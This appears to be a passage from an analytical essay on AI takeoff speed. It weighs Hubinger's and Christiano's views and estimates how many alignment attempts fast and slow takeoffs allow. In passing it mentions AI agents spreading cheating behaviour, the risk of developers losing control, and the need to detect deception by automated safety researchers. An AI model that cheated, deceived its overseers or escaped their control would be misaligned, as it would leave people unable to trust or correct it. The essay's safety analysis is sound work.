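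Hubinger and Christiano may disagree less about today's safeguards than about how soon much more powerful systems will arrive. Gray Swan's lowest rates fit Hubinger's view that present models are manageable. The spread of cheating between agents and the unreliability of interpretability tools support Christiano's view that developers have no fix they can depend on, though this evidence doesn't prove that the fixes will fail. Partial safeguards might be enough if AI improved slowly and researchers kept strengthening them. But Christiano, as quoted by thezvi, thinks it quite likely that developers would lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion.

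### Months or a decade

Suppose it takes six months to train a model, study its faults and try out a fix. A ten-year takeoff allows 20 attempts, and a six-month takeoff allows one. If automated researchers did all this work ten times as fast, the six-month takeoff would allow ten attempts, but people would have only about 18 days to check each one. Each model would also improve on the last by twice as much as in the ten-year takeoff, because the same total gain in capabilities would be spread over ten models instead of 20.

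In a takeoff lasting months, people would have to rely on safeguards that were nearly ready at the start and on research by AI systems they could not fully check. Vaccine factories and trained inspectors would already have to exist. A complete explanation of how neural networks work would probably come too late unless AI produced it, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff would do better to develop tools that are useful within 18 months. The most valuable preparation may be to test automated safety researchers now, while people can still understand their methods and detect deception.

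Developers could also assign more of their automated workforce to safety. In the example at the start of this section, safety research had to become about 39% faster to be ready in time. That would take roughly 55% more researchers if doubling their number makes work about 1.7 times as fast, as in one version of Jones's growth model. Amodei's proposed waiting period would encourage companies to make this shift because it exempts safety work. Extra researchers would help much less with problems where nobody can tell good work from bad.

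A decade-long takeoff would leave time for slower methods. Researchers could learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems, return to the goal of fully understanding neural networks, and check automated work before relying on it. Even ten years would be too short if MIRI is right that alignment could take several generations of human researchers. In that case, a soft takeoff would be safe only if AI did most of the research and people had a way to trust the results.
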